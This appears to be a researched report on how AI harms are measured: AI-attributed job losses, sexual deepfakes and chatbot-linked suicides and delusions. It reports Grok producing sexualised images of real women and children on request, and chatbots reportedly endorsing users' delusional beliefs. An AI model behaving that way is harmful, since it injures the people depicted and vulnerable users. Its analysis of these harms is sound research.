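By 2026 Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users, according to The Express Tribune. The effect of weaker moderation on that year's surge in AI ads can't be isolated, because the software had also become much better and cheaper, and many of the ads came openly from party organisations, which rules on covert manipulation would not have stopped. Meta's figure of less than 1%, the most reassuring number from 2024, depended on professional fact-checking, so it has no American equivalent for 2026.

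## Job loss

Statistical offices count jobs much more thoroughly than anyone counts deepfakes or cloned voices. Their household surveys find people who have lost work whether or not they know AI was involved, so unrecognised harm is less of a problem here than in fraud. But the surveys do not record why a job disappeared, and comparing job losses with fears about AI requires knowing the cause. Employers give a reason for some layoffs, and economists try to infer the cause from payroll records.

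### Two different fears

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Another 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference, and 14% were unsure. The question asked what people expected, though Pew presents the rise as growing worry over job loss. In 2024, 56% of adults were highly concerned about job loss, fewer than the 64% who expected it.

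In September, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers surveyed by Gallup worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The question covers all technology, so the 27% can include workers who fear robots as well as those who fear chatbots.

The two results are compatible. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, the 71% would be right, but nine in ten workers would still have no reason to fear for their own jobs.

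Expectations of job loss have risen most among the young, as Pew's figures by age show.

| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Adults under 30 may have changed their minds because of what they read, or because they and their friends could not find work. Pew did not ask why. The second explanation fits the payroll evidence, which shows that workers in their early twenties are the only age group that has clearly fallen behind.

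### Why the 2026 figures cannot refute a twenty-year forecast

American employers have about 158 million people on their payrolls. If AI eliminated a tenth of those jobs at a steady pace by 2046, nearly 16 million jobs would disappear, or about 66,000 a month. Employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, and that total often changes by more than 100,000 from one month to the next. Even if every lost job meant a layoff, AI would add about 4% to the monthly total, which would be easy to miss among the usual fluctuations.

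Job losses from AI would probably be slower in the early months than later, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Some AI researchers expect machines to be able to do all human work within decades, and payroll records from 2026 cannot rule that out.

Pew's question also doesn't specify what "fewer jobs" is compared with. It could mean fewer than today, which somebody can check in 2046, or fewer than there would have been without AI. In a growing country, the second might be true even if the number of jobs rises every year. Current statistics can test claims about the present, such as that AI has already caused mass unemployment. They are only weak evidence about the forecast, because they can show only whether the changes it implies have started.

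### The reasons employers give

The most quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. Every month it totals the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. It began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary of the same report, lists 20,992 cuts attributed to AI in November and 142,393 over the eleven months, or 21% of all cuts announced in that period. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) lists 54,694 cuts attributed to AI in the same months of 2025.

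AI-attributed cuts rose by 160%, while total announced cuts fell by 41%. The total fell partly because government bodies had announced roughly 300,000 cuts in 2025. Excluding government cuts, it fell by about a quarter.

The monthly figures vary too much to reflect how fast software takes over work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, 40% of that month's total. October's figure must have been below 1,312, because November's was more than 16 times as large. The 97% difference between May and October came from when large companies made their announcements.

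One company may account for much of the jump in November. Procter & Gamble, based in Ohio, said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year before, and cuts announced in Ohio rose from 1,380 to 15,790. The published summary does not list cuts by company, but if Procter & Gamble is behind most of these, the November count includes job losses that will be spread over about four years. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the counts, noted that consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI as a reason for cuts, which previously technology companies had done almost alone.

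### AI-attributed cuts as a share of all layoffs

A count of announced job cuts needs to be compared with total layoffs and dismissals. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that total each month from a survey of about 21,000 workplaces. Its November 2026 figure is not out yet, so the two sources can be compared only for January to October.

For the numerator, subtracting November's 20,992 from the eleven-month total leaves 121,401 cuts attributed to AI. The denominator has to be added up from monthly figures, in thousands. January's was 1,660, according to YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026). February's 1,714 and March's 1,867 follow from Khaleej Times' *US job openings drop in March; hires increase sharply* (2026). FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), a page from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, lists 1,761, 1,785, 1,702, 1,768 and 1,641 for May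 to September, and an earlier version of the FRED page has 1,667 for April. October's was 1,567, as Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, reported. The sum is about 17.13 million. (The Bureau revises its estimates, so a total taken from a single release would differ slightly.)

121,401 / 17,130,000 = 0.7%

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | All layoffs and discharges | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
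| January to October | 121,401 | 17.13 million | 0.7% |
| May alone | 38,579 | 1.76 million | 2.2% |
| October alone | under 1,312 | 1.57 million | under 0.1% |

Employers publicly blamed AI for about one layoff in 140. Those layoffs amount to one in 1,300 payroll jobs, a far smaller share than the 27% of workers who told Gallup they were worried. Those workers may reasonably have been thinking more than ten months ahead, and a job can become obsolete without a layoff, for instance when a worker retires and the employer doesn't replace them.

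AI's true share of layoffs could be well above 0.7%, because the Challenger count covers only announced cuts. Companies announced 617,189 cuts for any reason from January to October, according to Challenger figures cited in *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026). That is 3.6% of all layoffs and discharges, and nobody has recorded whether AI played a part in the rest. If AI were responsible for the same share of the unannounced layoffs as of the announced ones, about 20%, the total would be 3.4 million, which is not believable because the unannounced layoffs include those of builders, waiters and shop assistants.

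Companies that expect bad publicity from blaming AI for job cuts can call them restructuring. They can also drop freelancers and contractors, who do not appear on their payrolls. Above all, they can shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, which adds nothing to the count of AI-related layoffs or to the total.

The denominator, 17.1 million layoffs and discharges, includes dismissals for misconduct, the end of seasonal jobs, and temporary layoffs of more than a week (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2026). If these made up a third of the total, the ratio for the rest would be 1.1%.

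Employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts that it did not cause. A company that hired too many people in 2021 looks better to investors if it describes the correction as a move to AI. The title of CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* suggests that trade publications have become wary of this. Some employers also cut staff to pay for AI. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that Meta and Microsoft together eliminated 23,000 positions on one day in April and cited AI investment as the reason. In one sense AI caused those job losses, but a company can make such cuts without having any software that does the workers' jobs.

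Legal filings give a rough check on whether companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs. American employers above a certain size must give official notice of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 New York State's form has asked whether AI or automation was a cause. In the first months, no employer ticked the box. Either companies credit AI more freely to investors than on a government form, or they don't want regulators to know. A more useful test would be whether an employer can name the tasks that software has taken over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes similar advice to Challenger and to Lightcast, a labour-data company.

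### Hiring that did not happen

Payroll records avoid the question of motive because they count a company's employees rather than rely on its statements about them. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses anonymised records from ADP, a payroll company. The Stanford economists first circulated it in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026. It follows firms that stayed in the data throughout the period, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

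The economists then ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, and divided them into five groups. Labour economists call the top groups the most "exposed" to AI, which refers to what AI could do in a job, whatever its actual use.

Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. The picture differs for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, employment there would also stand at 110% of its old level instead of 89%. The shortfall is

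1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

or 19%. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth elsewhere, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points. The first version gave 13% as its main result, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 19% because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

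The comparison may also count some people twice. If exposed jobs and other jobs each employ 100 young workers, and AI keeps five people out of exposed jobs who then find work in the others, the groups will have 95 and 105 workers. The method would show a gap of 9.5%, although exposed employment fell by only 5% and nobody is out of work. The actual 10% growth in less exposed jobs may include young people who would have preferred to be programmers.

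Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced the gap mainly to reduced hiring, not to more people leaving or losing their jobs, so most of it doesn't appear in layoff statistics, including Challenger's count. They also found that pay adjusted less than employment. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. They based this distinction on records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with one.

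The economists do not claim that AI caused the gap between more and less exposed occupations, and three of their results are reasons for caution. These occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. It also shrinks when the economists compare only occupations with similar levels of education.

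That last result has two possible explanations, and payroll data alone cannot distinguish between them. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the exposure measure partly reflects education. Or AI may compete most directly with what universities teach, such as written rules and standard procedures, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study was trying to find.

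In their favour, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain if high rates were the main cause. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists the widening gap first among the patterns that the new data strengthen. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which produced the study, will keep testing the result in public through a dashboard of monthly figures by age and exposure, described in its *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

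### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses a broader measure. It asks how far the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT appeared. If s is an occupation's share of all workers, the change between two dates is

D = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |s now − s then|

Suppose 50% of a country's workers are clerks, 30% are nurses and 20% are electricians, and a few years later the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. Then D is 5%, because five in every hundred workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

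Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the Lab's finding that the labour market was broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than it did when the internet was spreading, and part of the change had begun before ChatGPT. The findings run only to mid-2025, so they are less current than the ADP data, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

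The Yale and Stanford results do not conflict, because an effect confined to young workers would barely move the Lab's measure, D. Suppose, for illustration, that three million Americans aged 22 to 25 work in exposed occupations. If that is 19% fewer than there would otherwise have been, about 700,000 are missing. If they all now worked in other occupations, D would rise by about 0.4 points. If employers had filled the same posts with older workers, D would not rise. The missing workers would add about 0.4 points to the unemployment rate if they were all looking for work, and less if some had taken other jobs or gone back to university. A harm of that size could therefore look like ordinary variation in the national figures, even though 700,000 is more than three times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023.

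### Unemployment, productivity and labour's share

National figures show a healthy labour market. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, and employers added 165,000 jobs that month. Job openings reached 7.739 million, the most since May 2024. Irwin (2026) pointed out in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services, which many people consider vulnerable to AI, led the increase, while the layoff rate held steady.

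Openings are weaker evidence than hires, because an employer can advertise a post without filling it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton which found that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. The hiring data are less encouraging. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, described the market in May as "definitely not broken" but hardly moving, since few people were leaving their jobs. When few people leave, few jobs open up for newcomers, so young workers could struggle even if AI had no effect. That would explain why young workers do worse than older ones, but not why they do badly in occupations exposed to AI and well in others.

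Productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise if AI takes over a lot of work and output stays the same. The effect would be hard to see at first. If AI eliminated a tenth of jobs over 20 years while output grew at its previous rate, productivity growth would be about half a percentage point a year faster. Quarterly estimates vary by more than that, and the Bureau often revises them. A rise would not prove that AI had displaced workers, because workers who use AI to produce more also raise productivity and may keep their jobs.

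Labour's share of income, the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, should fall if companies spend on software instead of wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% for American non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. But the share was above 60% in 2000, and most of the fall since then came before ChatGPT existed. Economists have attributed it to trade, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI could be adding to the decline now, but one can't tell how much from the overall share.

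### What economists disagree about

Economists disagree less about AI's current effect on jobs than headlines suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI has caused no visible economy-wide job loss, and the Budget Lab reached the same conclusion. Economists still disagree about whether AI is the reason young workers are doing badly in certain occupations, and about what will happen next.

Sceptics first question the timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies were already regretting their pandemic hiring. Few firms made serious use of generative AI in 2023, when the gap opened, so a large effect that early would be surprising. It is still unclear how many workers use AI. The Next Web reports Pew's finding that 21% use it at work, while the studies that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite put adoption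 close to 50%. If the lower figure is right, AI has had less opportunity to replace workers.

Sceptics also cite a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The study is good evidence that AI has had little effect on people who already have these jobs, but much weaker evidence about people who were not hired, because it mostly followed those in work.

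Economists who think AI is responsible point to the difference between age groups. High interest rates should hurt workers of all ages in a sensitive industry, but experienced workers in the same exposed occupations show no comparable gap. In a second study, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger compared American firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that had not. Junior employment fell at the adopters relative to the other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that is already reorganising may both adopt AI and hire fewer juniors.

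The evidence that AI has some effect on entry-level hiring is now fairly strong, because studies with different data and different weaknesses agree on its direction. The size of the effect is poorly established. The 19% estimate is more likely too high than too low, because national surveys show a weaker pattern, the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and some young people have moved into less exposed jobs.

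The disagreement about the future is partly about what protects experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a recent graduate has, and complements the judgement that people acquire on the job. If that remains true, AI will mainly make it harder to start a career, and companies may run short of experienced staff in ten years. If better systems acquire the judgement too, older workers will lose their protection, and the effects on young workers will have been an early warning, as the "canaries" in the paper's title imply. Past waves of technology mostly ended with more jobs and higher pay, and optimists regard that as the best guide available. Pessimists reply that earlier machines took over only some of the things people could do and left them other work, which AI may not.

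### Why incident databases hardly register job loss

To be recorded as an incident, a harm must involve an event that somebody can date and describe. A layoff announcement qualifies, at least if the employer mentions AI, and a database might then record thousands of lost jobs as one incident. But most of the payroll evidence concerns people whom companies did not hire, and their cases involve no such event. Reduced hiring could therefore harm hundreds of thousands of people while its reporting rate is close to zero.

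When AI gradually devalues artists' work, a harm that Li and colleagues mention, an artist may at least recognise their own style in a generated picture. But if a hundred graduates fail to get marketing jobs, perhaps ten would have got one if AI did not exist, and nobody can say which ten. Doctors have the same problem with air pollution. They know that it causes heart attacks because cities with dirtier air have more of them, but they can rarely say that it caused a particular patient's.

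Databases can also record job loss that has not happened, as the OECD's monitor does with the forecast for Germany. A database built from news will contain many forecasts, warnings by chief executives and layoff announcements. Their number depends on how much people talk about AI and jobs, so it could rise in a year when employment in exposed occupations did not change.

Researchers can use survey and payroll data to detect job losses spread over millions of people because the data cover everybody in a sample, affected or not, and allow comparisons between groups. Such losses are harder to record in an incident database, since a rejected applicant has only a form letter to submit and someone who would have applied for a job that the company never advertised has no document at all.

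## Sexual deepfakes

Unlike a rejected job applicant, the target of a sexual deepfake has evidence to send to an incident database if she knows the image exists, but she will rarely want more people to see it. Critics often call sexual deepfakes the AI harm that the public overlooked, arguing that polls and headlines focused on fake politicians while people made fake nudes of classmates and colleagues. Testing that claim requires evidence of how common the harm was and whether people worried about it.

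Records of sexual deepfakes are much more complete for children than for adults. Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries, and several organisations search for them or collect reports of them. Nobody does this for adults on a comparable scale, so estimates of the number of adult victims come mainly from surveys.

### Asking people whether it has happened to them

A 2024 study by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. About 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted to being perpetrators. If 1% of respondents had falsely said they were victims, by mistake or as a joke, nearly half of the victim reports would be false. The survey also misses victims who don't know the images exist.

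Rates look higher among young people. Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been targets of sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, one child in 25 had been a target.

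In a survey of American high-school students by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, 15% said they knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in 2023–24. A single case in a school of 1,000 could lead hundreds of pupils to say yes, so the figure is better evidence of how many schools have had a case than of how many victims there are. The four surveys differ in age group, country and period, so comparing them by date would not show a trend.

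### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts look for images of child sexual abuse online and get them removed. In 2025 they identified 4,586 realistic AI-made images, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images they recorded, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

The charity has published several growth rates that differ widely. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-made images and videos for 2025, a rise of 14%. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts 491 reports that contained such material, up 154% from 193. Both rates can be right because one report can cover a single file or hundreds.

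*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, not counting videos, 40% more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for images. The combined total of images and videos rose 14% to 8,029 that year, which implies about 7,040 in 2024, when the IWF counted only 13 videos. Images must therefore have fallen by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from 13 to about 3,400. At the pace of early 2026, the year would end with about 12,600 images, roughly 1.8 times the 2024 figure, which is fast growth but slower than the headline suggests.

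Files can't be counted as separate children, because some offenders produce large sets of images of the same child. The analysts must also recognise an image as AI-made, which has become harder because the over-polished look they partly relied on stopped being a useful sign in 2025. Some AI-made images are probably among the 99% counted as ordinary photographs. AI-made images can also involve real children, since offenders often use pictures of actual victims to produce new images.

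### What was in NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

When online companies find child sexual abuse material on their services, American law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes the reports to police. Its CyberTipline received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Such reports rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025 (NCMEC 2025). The total for 2025 was 1.5 million.

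Journalists interpreted this as a surge in new AI-made abuse images. The New York Times made that claim in a July 2025 headline, using an earlier figure of 485,000 reports for the same half-year, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated it. But 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, which was not known as a source of such images, and for six months nobody outside the company could explain why.

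Bloomberg learned in January 2026 that Amazon had been scanning pictures and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. Its software compared each file with a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reported any close match. None of the files it reported were AI-made. The confusion arose partly because the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn criticized in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Pfefferkorn had already found that companies ticked the box for different reasons, such as a user's attempt to make an image or an old image in a training set.

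Most of Amazon's reports didn't concern abuse images of any kind. Amazon had set its matching software to accept loose matches, and staff checked the results only later. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley that 99.6% of its 1,098,047 reports for 2025 were false matches. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest.

NCMEC has since cut its 2025 total to "more than 400,000". The table combines Amazon's figure with the breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

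| AI-related reports for 2025 | Number | New AI-made abuse images? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,098,047 | No |
| Abuse images other companies found in training data | 12,000+ | Probably few |
| Users making or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000+ | Yes |
| Users trying to make them from an uploaded file | 30,000+ | Attempts |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file | 145,000+ | Some, share unknown |
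| Other uses, such as exploitation by chat | 3,000+ | No |
| AI's role unclear | 200,000+ | Unknown |

Scans of training data account for about 74% of the original 1.5 million reports, and those that clearly concern AI-made abuse images account for about 0.5%. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a larger figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That figure is the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows, and most of it comes from the fifth, where the description does not make clear whether the user ended up with a new image. Half of the corrected total is in the last row, so the true number could be from 7,000 to more than 300,000.

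Amazon's part of the count rose as it scanned more files. The abuse images it confirmed were already on the web, and finding them kept them out of its models, so the scanning reduced harm if it affected harm at all.

Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC still received 400,000 in 2025, six times its 2024 total of 67,000. If that 2024 total includes all 30,759 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year, reports from everyone else rose elevenfold.

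Much of that remaining growth may come from companies reporting more. OpenAI, the second-largest source, says it filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Its number of weekly users grew about fourfold in roughly the same period, so reports per user rose about twentyfold. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to new features that accept images and to greater capacity for reviewing cases. It also notes that several reports can concern the same user or file. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

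A change in the law had a similar effect on another NCMEC category. Starting in 2024, Congress required companies to report child sex trafficking, and their reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and considers the new figures a more realistic picture of the crime.

The same reporting system also misses AI-made images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 of the files they received as AI-made, but the companies that sent them had marked only about 11,000. In 2025, a count based on the companies' labels would also have included a million reports unrelated to AI-made files.

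The correction spread more slowly than the error. The New York Times amended its story a day after publication to say that the 485,000 reports also included attempts to create material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that this was still wrong about most of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the child-safety institute Childlight used the revised figures to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023. Childlight warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge, but its percentage counts each of the 200,000 unclear reports the same as a confirmed case.

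### Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request and post the result publicly. The New York Times (2026) reviewed Grok's posts and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them, or 41%, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days.

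A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. CCDH applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok had made, which gave its figure of 3 million. The sample is large enough that chance hardly affects this total. Chance matters more for CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of minors, which corresponds to only about 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes by the software that judged the images would widen it.

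According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, and it did not determine consent, so it is unclear how many of the 3 million images harmed somebody. Some will have shown invented people, or users who had asked for a picture of themselves. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's category is not a legal one. Even if nine-tenths of the 3 million images were harmless, the remaining 300,000 in 11 days would far exceed the few thousand a year that the IWF finds.

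Most of this came from exposure, because a tool that had previously required a visit to an obscure website was suddenly available inside a large social network. X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 and 9 January and added further blocks days later. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still online on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still online, and in October the British regulator Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its inquiry.

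The OECD's monitor records the 3 million images as one incident, *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). Researchers could count the images only because Grok posted them publicly. When someone uses a private app to make a fake nude of a colleague, researchers have nothing to sample.

### Why victims seldom report

Many victims never learn of the image. Those who do often know the person responsible. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse images in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Reporting can mean accusing a relative or classmate and showing the image to a stranger. Children who call the British helpline Childline about fake images are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn", a children's charity says in IWF's *Hundreds of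 kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). In Thorn's survey, 62% of young people said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of the about 70 victims surveyed had done so.

Very few reports come from victims themselves. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports of child exploitation of every kind in 2025, and about 5,700 of them came from victims. In Britain, under-18s can ask the Report Remove service to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In 2025, 397 of its reports involved images the child believed were fake. Britain has about 4 million people aged 13 to 17. If 40,000 of them, or one in a hundred, had been targets that year, the service would have heard from about 1% of those targets.

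Report Remove received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Children were first able to mark an image as fake in 2025, so some of the rise may come from more of them finding the option.

Recorded cases rose much more sharply in South Korea. Police there recorded 180 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2023 and 297 from January to July 2024. In late August, journalists exposed chat groups on the messaging app Telegram in which members shared fake images of students from particular schools and universities, and the police began a crackdown. The total for 2024 was 1,202 cases, so the monthly average more than quadrupled after July. Victims probably searched for their own images, found them and reported them because they expected to be taken seriously. Offenders are unlikely to have become four times as active just as the police began looking for them.

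Despite these problems, the sources agree on several points. Victims are overwhelmingly female (97% of the AI-made images in the IWF's 2025 data showed girls), although boys are the usual targets of a related crime, blackmail over real nude pictures. The offender is often somebody the victim knows, and most suspects in the South Korean cases were teenagers. AI-made images are a small but growing share of known child abuse images. Headlines usually report the speed of that growth, on which the sources disagree.

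### Did worry lag behind?

Sexual deepfakes predate most of the polling on AI harms. In 2019 Deeptrace, a company that sold deepfake detection, found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% as non-consensual pornography. That year, 63% of Americans surveyed by Pew said altered videos and images caused a great deal of confusion about current events. The question was about misinformation, a rare use of the technology at the time. Pew's 2024 list also had no item on sexual images, only the broad one on impersonation.

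Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, surveyed 1,403 British adults for a 2024 paper. At least 91.8% were concerned that deepfakes could add to child sexual abuse material online, and about as many were concerned about distrust of information and the manipulation of opinion. Because more than nine in ten were concerned about every item, the results don't rank the harms. UNICEF found that children's concern varied widely between countries, with up to two-thirds in some worried that someone could use AI to make fake sexual images.

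In an IWF poll published in March 2026, 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. People can support such a policy without worrying much. The behaviour of legislators is at least as informative, because politicians seldom agree widely on something voters don't care about. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 to make platforms remove intimate images, including deepfakes, posted without consent. A European Union ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect this week, as Vergnolle notes.

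Pollsters were clearly late to ask about sexual deepfakes, but the evidence that the public was late to worry about them is weak. Nobody measured this worry in 2019, and it was already high when first measured. The fear may also be spread unevenly in ways that don't show up in national averages, since women in the Turing survey were significantly more likely than men to report fears about deepfakes.

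Survey questions about AI's effect on "you" may miss this harm for another reason. Li and colleagues analysed 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people other than the user. Making a sexual deepfake of someone takes only a photograph, so even people who have never used AI can be victims. Respondents' own use of AI is therefore the wrong measure of their exposure to this harm.

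## Chatbots, suicide and delusions

Most of the people whom chatbots have allegedly harmed were users themselves, whereas people can be targets of sexual deepfakes without ever having used AI. The number of chatbot users, which is in the hundreds of millions, is therefore a sensible measure of exposure to these harms. In a group that large, some people will die by suicide or become delusional whatever the software does.

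### How the cases entered the record

Belgian newspapers reported in March 2023 that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and its backer Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes that suit and one that a California couple brought against OpenAI in August 2025. By early November 2025 ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tort case tracker* listed 13 product liability suits, five against Character.AI and Google and eight against OpenAI. Five of the eight concerned suicides. A father sued Google over his son's death a few months later, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). (In the United States,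 anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

Plaintiffs filed another 13 suits against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, as many in two days as the tracker had found in total a year earlier. This doesn't mean that harm doubled, because eight of the suits came from state attorneys general, who shared lawyers and long identical passages, and a ninth concerned the collection of children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Of the other four, one is over the death of a 15-year-old and two are over what Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, calls AI-induced psychosis.

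These are allegations, and the suits may end without a finding on whether chatbots caused the deaths. In January 2026 the parties to Garcia's case agreed to settle, according to AI Directory, a software listings site. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and a court could agree with them without deciding whether its chatbot caused any deaths.

Delusions are less likely to be recorded than deaths. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 online reports, collected between August 2025 and February 2026, from people who said a chatbot had harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. The sample included only people who reported harm, so the 55% rate of apparent delusions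 can't be used to estimate the risk to an ordinary user.

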